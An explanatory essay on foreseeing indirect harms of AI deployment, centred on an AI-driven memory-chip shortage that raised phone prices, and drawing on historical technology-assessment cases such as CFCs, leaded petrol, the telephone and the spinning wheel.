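# Anticipating the indirect harms of widespread AI deployment

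## Indirect harm and how shared infrastructure carries it

An indirect harm of artificial intelligence (AI) is a harm that reaches people through other people's responses to the technology. It can occur even when the AI works as intended and nobody misuses it. For example, chip makers might shift production to serve data centres, employers might stop hiring trainees, or readers might stop visiting websites that a chatbot summarises for them. Each decision can be sensible for whoever makes it and still harm people who had no say in it. Governments, companies and academics have tried for decades to foresee such effects, for many technologies besides AI, with mixed success. This is difficult partly because the harm depends on how people respond, and an engineer can test a model for a year and learn little about what chip makers, employers or readers will do once it is on sale.

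A typical indirect harm comes about in five steps:

1. People put an AI system to use.
2. Its use changes what something costs, or what it pays someone to do.
3. People, firms or institutions change their behaviour. This is *adaptation*.
4. The new behaviour strains a system that others share.
5. People who depend on that system lose something, whether or not they have ever used AI.

The immediate effects of a technology, such as new demand for chips, are its *first-order effects*. The effects of people's responses are *second-order effects*, which include indirect harms.

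*Infrastructure* here means a shared system that many activities depend on and few can leave. Examples include power grids, chip supply and institutions such as the labour market. The difficulty of leaving matters most, because someone who dislikes chatbots can ignore them but can't opt out of the price of electricity. When one group takes up capacity faster than anyone can add it, everyone else on the system gets less or pays more.

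### A worked case: memory chips

Every phone and computer contains two kinds of memory chip: DRAM, which holds whatever the device is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps files when the power is off. AI servers need far more of both per machine. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, describes how supplying AI servers left less memory for phones and computers. The three biggest memory makers, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and Micron, have limited factory space, and a silicon wafer used for an AI server can't be used for a phone. They moved production towards memory for AI servers because it earned them higher margins.

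The analysts estimated that memory makes up 15 to 20% of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone. If the cost of memory rises by 350%, roughly what IDC later recorded, the parts cost 50 to 70% more unless the maker fits less memory. A company with thin margins then has to raise the price, cut the specification or drop the model.

IDC also counts phone shipments every quarter, and it is the source of nearly all the figures below. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) covers the third quarter of 2026. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) covers the second. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026), an article on the technology site Android Authority, reports IDC's forecast of 2 December 2026.

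| Link in the chain | Figure | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers commit capacity | Supply agreements and AI orders take about half of DRAM and NAND capacity | Estimate | Gangwar |
| Memory becomes dearer | Cost up about 350% since 2025 | Measured | IDC |
| Phone makers drop cheap models | Phones under $100 down almost 60%, second quarter of 2026 | Measured | Popal and colleagues |
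| Fewer phones ship | Down 22.0% to 255.3 million, third quarter of 2026 | Measured (preliminary) | IDC |
| The average phone costs more | Up 28.7% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027, to $682 | Forecast | Gangwar |
| The market keeps shrinking | Down 14% in 2026 and 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million phones | Forecast | Gangwar |
| Cheap phones become scarce | Phones under $200: 533 million in 2025, about 180 million in 2027 | 2025 measured, 2027 forecast | Gangwar |

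The figure in the first row adds supply agreements to AI orders, and phone makers sign supply agreements too. IDC noted in December 2025 that Apple and Samsung secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead. AI's own share of the world's memory could therefore be lower than half.

GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average price rises when cheap models disappear, even if no individual price changes. That effect looks large here. IDC's figures imply an average of about $455 in 2025. If phones under $200 sold for $140 on average (a guess) and every price stayed the same, a fall in their market share from 42% in 2025 to 19% in 2027 would lift the overall average to about $580, which is more than half of the forecast rise. Some of that shift is itself a price rise, since a $190 phone that now costs $210 has left the cheap tier. Still,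 a buyer with $120 to spend may find no new phone at all, rather than one that costs 29% more.

The forecasts deserve less trust than the counts. In December 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario for 2026 was a 5.2% fall in smartphone shipments, with prices up 6 to 8%. IDC (2026) forecast a 12.9% fall in February, and Popal and colleagues forecast 16.7% in August. The following December, the forecast fall eased to 14%, but IDC also cut its 2027 outlook by 72 million phones. Counterpoint, a rival firm, expects 2027 shipments to be about 81% of the 2025 total, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026). IDC's figures imply about 75%.

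The causal claim rests on the analysts' reading of the market, which is well supported but hard to confirm, because the memory business has always gone through booms and busts and nobody can observe a 2026 without the data centres. The evidence for the last step of the chain is weaker still, because shipment data cover phones rather than the people who use them. Francisco Jeronimo, a vice president at IDC, says that many buyers are keeping their old phones longer. That is a mild nuisance for some of them, but others could be left with a phone that no longer runs their bank's app, and the shipment data don't show how many people are in each group.

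### Misuse, accident and structure

Writers on AI risk often divide it into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accident, where a system behaves in a way its makers didn't want. The memory shortage fits neither category, because the data centres work as intended and buying chips for them isn't misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories direct attention to the last step before a harm, and so to one bad user or one faulty system. As a complement, they proposed a *structural perspective*, which looks at how a technology changes people's environment and incentives. *Structural risk* is risk that arises from such changes.

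Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause and widen the war. Armies mobilised by train on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and mobilise fully or not at all. Even a state that only wanted to defend itself had little time to wait. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows how such a harm could come about but is weak evidence that it did.

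The structural perspective is based on what would happen if one actor behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user or making an engineer more careful reduces the risk of misuse or accident, but in many structural cases a change in one actor's behaviour leaves the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. The memory market fits this comparison only loosely, because it has just three dominant makers. If one of them had kept making phone memory, it would have given up profit but eased the shortage somewhat.

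Critics rightly complain that "structural risk" lumps together different things. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Whittlestone found people using the term for several distinct ideas. In one of their examples, incentives affected the people who built the AI. Engineers at Uber switched off a self-driving car's emergency brake because they feared the car would look overcautious beside its competitors, and a fatal crash followed in 2018. In another example, AI changes the incentives of governments by helping states find each other's hidden nuclear missiles, which makes a first strike more tempting. The eventual war might involve no AI at all. Clarke and Whittlestone conclude that structure is first of all a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. If so, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural.

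Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also objected to the word "structural" on moral grounds. In the discussion under Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, he argued that it suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed there was a case against the word, but still thought it often described reality better. In Krueger's view, talk of accidents leads people to think that developers need only take more care, when the incentives push them to take less.

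Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, proposed three categories for these harms. *Antecedent structural causes* are social conditions that precede the AI hazard, such as a commercial race in which a company releases a model before testing it properly. With *antecedent AI system causes*, the AI comes first and society changes around it, as Kilian thinks happened with social media algorithms. In *deleterious feedback loops*, AI and society keep making each other worse. The memory shortage would start as an AI system cause, perhaps with some feedback. In late 2025 phone makers shipped extra stock to sellers ahead of price rises, and in autumn 2026 some raised their production plans because they expected tighter supply, which adds demand for the scarce part.

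Kilian admits that the sorting is a chicken-and-egg problem, since every interaction sets off further ones. A bigger problem is that Kilian's examples of an AI system cause include using AI to design a bioweapon, which is misuse by any definition. The categories help identify where a chain of harm begins, but they don't separate indirect harm from other kinds of harm.

Indirect harm is narrower than structural risk because it must occur through someone's response to the technology in use. The Uber crash doesn't qualify because the car itself struck the victim, however much competition contributed to the brake being disabled.

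### Unintended and unanticipated

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, published by the sociologist Robert Merton in 1936, is the classic paper on this subject. Later writers often replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended", which loses a distinction, because people anticipate many effects that they don't intend. Merton's reasons why people miss consequences include ignorance, error and, less innocently, wanting the immediate result so badly that they don't examine the others.

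Presumably no memory maker intended to take phones away from poor buyers, but the harm had been anticipated by December 2025 at the latest. That month, IDC wrote that it expected makers of cheap phones to suffer most and to pass the cost on to their customers.

"Unintended" is the harder of the two words to pin down. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that people can call almost any bad result unintended afterwards unless someone specified the relevant intention beforehand. There is better evidence for anticipation, because a warning's date shows whether it came before the outcome.

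A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post borrows a finer scale from law. The scale runs from intent down through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one) and negligence (a chance that the person should have known about) to accident, where the person had no way to know. Krueger similarly argues that a known side effect is not an accident. An indirect harm can move up this scale while it continues, as evidence comes in and the firms involved carry on as before. Legal liability is a separate matter, since a chip maker has no general duty to keep cheap phones on sale. People also tend to learn about harms when a technology is already hard to change, a problem called the Collingridge dilemma.

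### Two hard cases

Many institutions rely on the effort of writing a submission to limit how many they receive. Anyone could always send hundreds of comments to a public consultation, but few people had the time. Großmann notes that AI makes comments and filings so easy to produce that they can overwhelm offices that expect only as many as people would write unaided. Some senders intend this, such as a campaigner who misuses AI to flood an agency and paralyse it. The overload can also come from people who each file one sincere objection because AI has, for the first time, made it easy.

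One way to classify the case is to imagine it without the malicious senders. If honest submissions would still overwhelm the agency, that part of the harm is indirect. If the overload disappears, it was misuse. But misuse can also lead to indirect harm. Suppose the agency responds with a filing fee or an identity check. People who never used AI then find it harder to be heard because the agency adapted, not because of anything the campaigner did to them. So the definition has to apply to each step in a sequence of events, and a single episode can contain both kinds of harm.

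Price rises pose a different difficulty because some people gain from them. Economists call an effect that reaches others only through prices a *pecuniary externality*. In a textbook competitive market, it moves money from buyers to sellers without making society as a whole poorer. The phone market has clear winners. Popal and colleagues expected its total value to grow by 6.3% in 2026, to $613 billion, even as shipments fell, and Apple's iOS to reach a record 23.6% share. They expected Android phone shipments to drop by 24.3% and emerging markets to shrink by more than 20%. Memory makers also gain, as do the people who use what the data centres produce.

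The shortage is still an indirect harm, because the definition requires only that some people end up worse off, whatever happens to the total. The textbook result also assumes competition, which is doubtful with three dominant suppliers, and the winners don't compensate the losers. Whether the data centres are worth their cost is a separate question, and answering it would require counting the gains.

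On its own, though, this definition would include every price change, so it needs a threshold of seriousness. The most useful threshold is probably whether people can do without what they lose or find a substitute. The same price rise can hurt both a hobbyist who waits a year for a new computer and a family that shares one failing phone, but the family has a much stronger claim.

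## What counts as having foreseen a harm

IDC's December 2025 warning about the memory shortage was right about the mechanism and the likely victims but badly wrong about the size, so it's hard to say whether its analysts foresaw the harm. Chip makers had already begun to move production when the warning came out. The warning was useful to a phone company planning next year's models, but it came far too late for anyone who might have built another chip factory.

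Most claims of foresight are harder to judge than this one, because they come without numbers or dates. Almost any disaster turns out to have been predicted by someone. That is weak evidence that others should have known, partly because people rarely look for those who predicted something else. A commentary from AIER, an American free-market institute, makes this complaint about the writer Michael Lewis, who chose his heroes because they turned out to be right about a crisis that everyone around them missed. Other people warned just as confidently of disasters that never came. For example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that famines would kill huge numbers of people in the 1970s. A reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor (2018) was unsure whether a book's advice on recognising good warnings would help anyone avoid mistakes like that one.

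Knowing the outcome also changes how likely it seems to have been. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, then asked how probable each ending would have looked beforehand. People rated the ending they had heard as more probable than people who had heard no ending did.

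A prediction as vague as "this technology will change how people work" is almost certain to come true, so people learn little when it does.

### A list of a hundred harms

Suppose a group lists 100 harms it expects from a new technology (the numbers are invented). Ten serious harms later occur, and eight of them are on the list. The list included 80% of the serious harms that occurred, but only 8% of its predictions came true. Both figures are correct, and the group's admirers and critics will each quote the one that supports their view.

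Suppose a group lists 100 possible harms, ten harms later occur, and eight of those were on the list. Whether this shows skill depends on how many plausible harms the group could have listed. If there were 1,000, a random choice of 100 would include one of the ten on average, so eight would be a remarkable result. If there were only 125, a random choice would include eight on average. In real cases nobody knows the number of plausible harms, so people who say a list was "better than chance" are usually guessing.

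A list of 100 predictions that is 92% wrong may still be worth having, because a government could cheaply watch an indicator for each one, even though it couldn't pass a law for each. The list would be more useful if the group had ranked its predictions. If seven of the eight correct ones were in the top twenty, about a third of those twenty would have come true.

### Four questions

A fairer test than "did someone predict it?" takes one harm and one method of looking for harms, and asks:

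1. **Was the knowledge available?** Could people at the time have known the facts on which the prediction depends?
2. **Would the method have produced the chain?** Would someone who applied it have got from the technology to the harm, step by step?
3. **Would it have stood out?** Would a reader have noticed this harm among all the others on the list?
4. **Could anyone have acted?** Did some person or body have the power to prevent or reduce the harm, and enough time to do it?

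Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Research is the remedy when nobody could have known about the harm, and a better foresight method would have changed nothing. More research would not help if everyone knew about the harm but nobody had the authority to act.

### Was the knowledge available? CFC refrigerants

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are the clearest case of a harm that nobody foresaw, at least for several decades. Engineers at Frigidaire, then part of General Motors, developed them as refrigerants because they don't burn or poison people, unlike several of the gases they replaced. According to Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, the research began in 1928, the company had patents by 1930, and production grew quickly from the late 1930s. By the mid-1930s scientists knew that a layer of ozone high in the atmosphere protects life from ultraviolet light.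 Nobody connected CFCs to the ozone layer until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their hypothesis that CFCs could deplete it.

CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms (Cl), which destroy ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
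ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and repeats the cycle, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they are stable, and that stability also lets them reach the ozone layer.

An assessor in 1935 might well have asked where all the gas would end up, but would have had no way to measure it in the open air and no reason to suspect the chlorine. By 1971, as Andrews notes, scientists were finding CFCs everywhere they looked, and in 1972 nineteen companies set up a panel to study what became of them. So a very alert person probably had a few years in which to beat Molina and Rowland to the discovery. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, also dates the first clear signal to 1974, though it acknowledges that some people think earlier clues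 went unnoticed.

The damage to the ozone layer was a direct harm, because CFCs caused it regardless of how people responded to them. With indirect harms, the missing knowledge is usually about how people will behave. That knowledge can seldom be traced to a discovery on a particular date, and someone can nearly always say afterwards that the incentives were obvious. This makes it too easy to conclude that an indirect harm could have been foreseen.

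### Would the method have produced the chain? The spinning wheel

In December 1973 the medieval historian Lynn White asked how far a clever contemporary could have foreseen the effects of several medieval inventions. In the published address, White (1974), in *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian*, traced one chain from the spinning wheel, which reached Europe in the thirteenth century, to the printing press:

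1. The wheel made thread cheaper, and so linen cheaper.
2. People bought far more linen shirts, sheets and towels.
3. Worn-out linen became rags, which were the best raw material for paper.
4. Cheap paper replaced parchment in ordinary books, leaving the scribe's wages as by far the largest cost.
5. Anyone who could write by machine now stood to make a lot of money, and Gutenberg did it.

White thought that a good cloth merchant could have foreseen the boom in linen, and that an assessor might reasonably have predicted cheaper paper, but greatly doubted that anyone could have seen further ahead. No single step is difficult to foresee, but each development could have led to something else. If each has five plausible consequences (another invented number), there are 3,125 different chains of five steps, and we can identify the one that ends with Gutenberg only in hindsight.

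The chain is also partly conjecture. White knew that paper in Bologna was already six times cheaper than parchment in 1280, but he admitted he had no proof that it kept getting cheaper relative to parchment. Gutenberg also needed metal type and a suitable ink, neither of which depended on spinning.

White's account of the cannon concerns a different weakness, a wrong assumption about why people adopt things. When cannon first appeared in Florence in 1326, they were expensive, slow and inaccurate. The trebuchet, a stone-thrower worked by a counterweight, could hit the same spot on a wall repeatedly. White judged that any rational assessor over the next hundred years would have advised armies to keep the trebuchet, yet by 1400 they had practically abandoned it. White's explanation was that rulers liked the roar and flash and gained status from owning something so extravagant. An assessor who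 assumed that armies buy whatever works best would have failed at the first step, predicting whether they would adopt cannon.

### Would it have stood out? The telephone

The fullest study of whether people foresaw a technology's social effects is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. It compares what happened with what people had predicted between the telephone's invention in 1876 and the Second World War.

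Some predictions were excellent. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell wrote to the organisers of a new telephone company in London, describing a network of wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office, where an operator could connect any two of them. At the time, most telephones came in pairs joined by a single wire. Bell reasoned by analogy with gas and water, which already reached houses through branching mains. Pool found that the best forecasts came from people in Bell's position, who understood the technology and also had to work out who would pay for it. These people could also build what they described, so Bell's letter was both a forecast and a business plan.

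Thinking about costs didn't always help people make good predictions. In 1878 William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, remarked that Americans needed telephones because they lacked servants, while Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. His reasoning was reasonable given wages at the time.

Forecasts about society were much more mixed. Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, though Pool noted that neither the police nor the telephone's developers had made that claim. Others expected it to help criminals. A summary of Pool's findings published by Elon University also lists predictions that the telephone would strengthen democracy, change how armies fight, take business from the post office, reduce loneliness, ruin the art of writing and let people move out of cities. John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, expected a world telephone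 system to make a common language necessary and unite everyone in brotherhood.

Several of these were at least partly right. The telephone did help people to live further from their work. It also made skyscrapers practical, as Carty pointed out, because without it messengers would have filled the lifts. But someone who read the whole list in 1900 would have learned only that the telephone might spread cities out, help criminals, help catch them and end war, with very little to show which of these deserved attention. Historians and social scientists were best placed to sort the list, but Pool found remarkably few serious forecasts or analyses by them of the telephone's social effects.

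So people did think of the telephone's effects, but little distinguished those effects from the other predictions on the list. A method that only produces more ideas would have made the list longer without helping anyone pick them out.

### Could anyone have acted? Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors who later led the work on CFCs, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stops engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and several American cities and states temporarily banned the fuel.

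The US Surgeon General called a conference on the lead additive in petrol in May 1925. Alice Hamilton, a physician and the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, opposed the additive there, as did Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale. Henderson expected exhaust fumes to poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. This is a fair description of the Collingridge dilemma, which was named half a century later. The manufacturers answered that the additive was essential and that nobody had shown any harm to the public. A government committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers. In 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban and asked for further research, most of which the industry paid for. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars,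 stopped in 2021. Herbert Needleman and David Gee wrote the chapter on lead in petrol for the European Environment Agency's second volume of case histories, published in 2013.

The danger of leaded gasoline was known in outline, and the warning about it was specific and prominent enough to fill newspapers. Hamilton and Henderson lacked evidence that small doses of lead harm people, particularly children, and researchers produced the most persuasive evidence only in the 1970s. The committee's decision was therefore less absurd in 1926 than it looks now. But cities and states had already shown that they could ban the fuel. Officials could have acted and decided not to, so the failure was in their decision rather than in foresight.

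Institutions with the authority to prevent a harm may still be unable to do so. Distillers at Salerno first made brandy in the twelfth century as a medicine, and by the fifteenth it was cheap. White counts five decrees against drunkenness in Frankfurt between 1361 and 1487, and the repetition suggests that the city probably wasn't enforcing them. In 1139 Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow except against infidels, and commanders soon got around the ban by treating all their enemies as infidels.

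Even when officials can act, the costs of prevention discourage them. Editors at the European Environment Agency point out that these costs are usually tangible and immediate, and it is clear who pays them, while the costs of doing nothing tend to be vague and distant. A forecast that specifies a decision and who could make it is more likely to overcome this reluctance than a general alarm. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) treats usefulness for action as a better measure of a forecast's success than accuracy. That is sensible, but accuracy still matters because people can act on a false forecast too.

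### Assessing an old technology as if it were new

Pool's book is an example of *retrospective technology assessment*. Ordinary technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's probable social, economic and environmental effects, made to inform public decisions. It became popular in the United States around 1970, and Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. The people doing this work had no track record, and testing their predictions directly would have taken decades. Anderson (2025), in *Choosing Our Technological Futures*, describes the alternative that they developed in the early 1970s:

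1. Choose a technology whose effects are now known, and a date early in its history.
2. Gather only the information that people could have had at that date.
3. Apply the methods of technology assessment to it.
4. Compare the result with what happened, and ask whether it would have helped anyone to avoid the harm.

Anderson's example is nuclear power. Would an early assessment have revealed that nobody had anywhere to put the waste for the long term?

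*A Retrospective Technology Assessment*, a study of submarine telegraphy edited by Coates and Finn (1979), starts with the transatlantic cable of 1866. The cable suits the method because the change was abrupt. News that had taken a week or more to cross the ocean by steamship now took minutes. An assessor in 1866 would also have had plenty of evidence, including two decades of telegraphs on land and an 1858 cable that had failed within weeks. People had welcomed the 1858 cable as a way to bring peace between nations, much as Carty later welcomed the telephone.

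The method relies on historians to establish what people knew and when, and several of them had doubts about it. By 1982 there was enough of this work for the historian Howard Segal to review it in *Assessing Retrospective Technology Assessment*. Assessors already know what happened, so someone who knows about Gutenberg will find the path from the spinning wheel to printing much sooner than a thirteenth-century merchant would, however strictly they limit their sources. Historians also often disagree about what effects a technology had, so the "known" effects may be no more certain than the forecast. Anderson notes that the method also assumes social change follows from past processes regularly enough for people to model it.

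White's example of the chimney combines these problems. Before chimneys, a lord's whole household ate and slept in one hall around a central fire. Chimneys let people heat separate rooms, so the rich withdrew to them, and White thought this increased snobbery and class consciousness. This would be an indirect harm in the strict sense, since the chimneys worked as intended and the damage came from how people used them. The poet William Langland complained about it in the 1370s, about two hundred years after chimneys had become common even among the poor. White doubted that anyone much earlier could have foreseen the harm, and by Langland's time nobody could reverse it. The argument is plausible, but a poem and a change in house design are weak evidence that chimneys caused class consciousness.

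More recent assessors seem to use history less carefully than the pioneers did. In *Eclectic, random, intuitive?*, Zimmer-Merkle and Fleischer (2017) found that when assessors refer to the past at all, they mostly rely on quick analogies and extrapolations, which many historians distrust.

Retrospective assessment is still useful for identifying methods that would have failed. Success is weak evidence that a method works, because the assessors already know what harm occurred. But if they can't make the method lead to that harm even with this knowledge and every document from the period, the method would almost certainly have missed it at the time.

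### Predicting devices and predicting effects

Scoring old predictions avoids the problem of assessors who know the outcome, because the forecasters wrote their predictions down without knowing what would happen. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Eight experts scored the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), and *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) analysed the result.

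The experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What?", as in "what were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard. The experts gave their best scores to cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst scores to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

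That result is worse than Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, within a factor of five, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%. As Muehlhauser argues, they should then have considered everything on the main list at least 83% likely, so they were very overconfident. It is harder to tell whether they had any skill, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items. Wording also caused problems, since the experts mostly agreed about satellite broadcasts but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

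About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to trends that forecasters could extend, since computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967.

Kahn and Wiener correctly forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere, but that forecast did not cover what would happen to typists, or to towns whose bank branches closed. Indirect harms begin after a forecast like this comes true, and no price curve shows how people will respond. The 80% figure therefore does not show that people can foresee the social effects of computing that often.

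In a 1968 book of forecasts for 2018, the Bell Labs engineer John R. Pierce correctly expected people to send pictures and text and to control distant computers over a network almost as universal as the telephone, but he added, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess." In his later essay *Go or Tell*, he argued that people in the past could imagine mechanical travel and electrical communication, but not the scattered yet connected way of life that cars, telephones and television produced. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore's judgment that most of the machines in the 1968 book had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated".

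Pool, who also contributed to the 1968 book, got further than Pierce thought possible. He began with a price trend, expecting computer storage to cost less than paper by 2018. He then asked how people would respond, and predicted that tax returns, census forms and other personal records would end up in computers where researchers could combine them. This raised a question about privacy, which he left open. His reasoning has only two or three steps, each resting on an obvious motive. Kahn and Wiener made a similar point in 1967, that developments which depend on large aggregates are easier to anticipate than those which need a special sequence of events, such as the path from spinning wheel to printing press. If so, the easiest harms to foresee are those close to a strong trend, as the memory shortage was.

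### False alarms

Case histories of ignored warnings don't show how often warnings are wrong if they are chosen because the warnings proved correct. Reading them can therefore make it seem that society should heed every warning. The European Environment Agency built its two volumes mostly from hazards that had proved real, and asked whether people could have acted sooner. A few chapters describe successes, and a summary by PreventionWeb mentions five cases in the second volume where a quick response worked.

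In a chapter on the opposite mistake, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated a risk that was trivial or didn't exist. They concluded that only four were false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, and the measures taken against saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Most of the others were real risks, risks that scientists still disputed, alarms that had led to no regulation, or cases where avoiding one risk had created another.

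Four out of 88 is about 5%, but that isn't the share of warnings that prove false, because the 88 include only cases that somebody had complained about, and most mistaken warnings are probably forgotten before anyone does. Hansen and Tickner were also studying mistakes in regulation, so they didn't count a false alarm as a false positive if regulators had ignored it. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a measure of foresight should include those alarms. The four also exclude disputed risks, some of which may never turn out to be real.

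The sorting could also have been affected by sympathy for the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act before they have proof of harm. The chapter appears in a volume that argues for the principle. In the same volume, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to vested interests and to scientists who demand too much evidence. Cambridge Network reports that critics see the principle as a blunt instrument used against new technologies. The count shows only that many entries on a list of famous false alarms may not be false alarms.

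False alarms can themselves do harm. In 1976 American officials feared a pandemic after swine flu broke out at an army base, and they vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also look false because people listened to it. Vanston writes that the best forecasts often don't come true, because decision-makers act to prevent the predicted outcomes. As a forecasting consultant, he has an interest in believing this, but it does happen. After 1974, scientists predicted heavy losses of ozone if the world kept making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the most damaging ones, and the worst of those losses never happened.

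People would also say "It didn't happen because we acted" after a false alarm, so the claim needs checking. One way is to check the timing. The swine flu vaccinations couldn't have stopped the virus, because it had stopped spreading months before they began. Another way is to look at places where people did less. Before 2000, many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned that these programs would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and very little went wrong, but little went wrong in countries that had spent far less, either. That suggests some of the work was unnecessary, though those countries relied less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed.

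Sometimes a predicted harm doesn't occur even though the reasoning was sound and nobody acted to prevent it. White argued that anyone in the 1280s could have worked out that eyeglasses would let older men keep their posts longer, and so hold up the careers of younger ones. The mechanism was probably real, but death rates rose in the following decades, even before the Black Death, and promotion became faster. Someone scoring that forecast by its outcome would mark it wrong.

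Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Zimmer-Merkle and Fleischer stress that expectations change what people do and therefore the future, as when phone makers' fear of a memory shortage added to the demand for chips.

Forecasters can make their predictions easier to judge by stating the conditions they depend on. "Cheap phones will become scarce by 2027 unless chip makers add capacity" is a better forecast than "cheap phones will become scarce", because a later judge can check whether anyone added capacity. Listing the steps in between, such as rising memory prices and cancelled models, makes the forecast better still. If the shortage never happens, the judge can see which step didn't occur.

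## Public technology assessment offices

A public technology assessment office studies how a technology might affect society and reports to legislators. The idea grew out of American research in the 1960s, some of it funded by NASA. The 1958 law that created NASA required it to study the benefits and problems that space activities might bring, and in 1962 NASA gave a grant to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The academy's *Space Exploration and Society* describes how the researchers looked for ways to anticipate, detect and measure the space programme's secondary effects on American life, both intended and unintended.

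The project produced three books. In *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), historians used railways as an analogy that might suggest what to look for but couldn't predict it. According to NASA (2013), they concluded that American railways had their greatest impact fifty years after the first lines opened. Twenty years in, builders were still adding more miles of canal than of railway, so an assessor at that point could still have taken the railway for a minor competitor of the canal.

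The social psychologist Raymond Bauer edited the second book, *Social Indicators* (1966). It proposed regular measures of how well people live, alongside economists' measures of output. With good indicators, a government might notice an effect that nobody had foreseen. Bauer then wrote *Second-Order Consequences* (1969) with Richard Rosenbloom and Laure Sharp. They concentrated on methods, and most of their cases traced the use of space technology in other industries, so readers learn more about how to look for second-order effects than about which ones the space programme had. NASA also had an obvious reason to prefer research on useful spin-offs to research on who lost out.

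### Two observations from 1969

In July 1969 a committee of the House of Representatives published *Technology* (1969), a National Academy of Sciences report by a panel chaired by the physicist Harvey Brooks. The panel wanted new federal bodies to consider the broad social consequences of advancing or holding back particular technologies, as Brooks explained in his Scientific American article *The Assessment of Technology* (1970). The report's most useful ideas are in an appendix, *Structuring the Tasks of Assessment and Response*.

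An assessment centred on a single technology will miss effects that several technologies produce together. The panel's example was the decline of American inner cities. Cars and better transport let businesses and better-off families move out. Many poor and Black residents couldn't follow, partly for lack of money and partly because of restrictions on where Black people could live, so they stayed unemployed even when the economy was doing well. Meanwhile, modern communications raised the expectations of the poor and the fears of the rich. A study of only cars or only television could easily have missed how these effects combined.

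The panel's remedy was to start some assessments from a part of society, such as housing or employment, and ask how every relevant technology might affect it. But the assessors may overlook a new technology, and they will find it hard to separate the effects of technology from those of other social trends. The memory shortage shows why both starting points are necessary. In 2023, people assessing either chatbots or the phone market had little reason to connect chatbots with cheap phones.

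The panel also noticed that some technologies are much easier to assess early than others. Power reactors and communications satellites begin as a few huge projects, usually publicly funded, so someone has to make an explicit decision that an assessor can inform. Cars, televisions, transistors and computers spread through many separate purchases that no single decision governs, and their significant effects become visible only after wide use. Governments still have more influence over these technologies than people tend to assume, because they build the roads, license the broadcasters and pay for much of the research.

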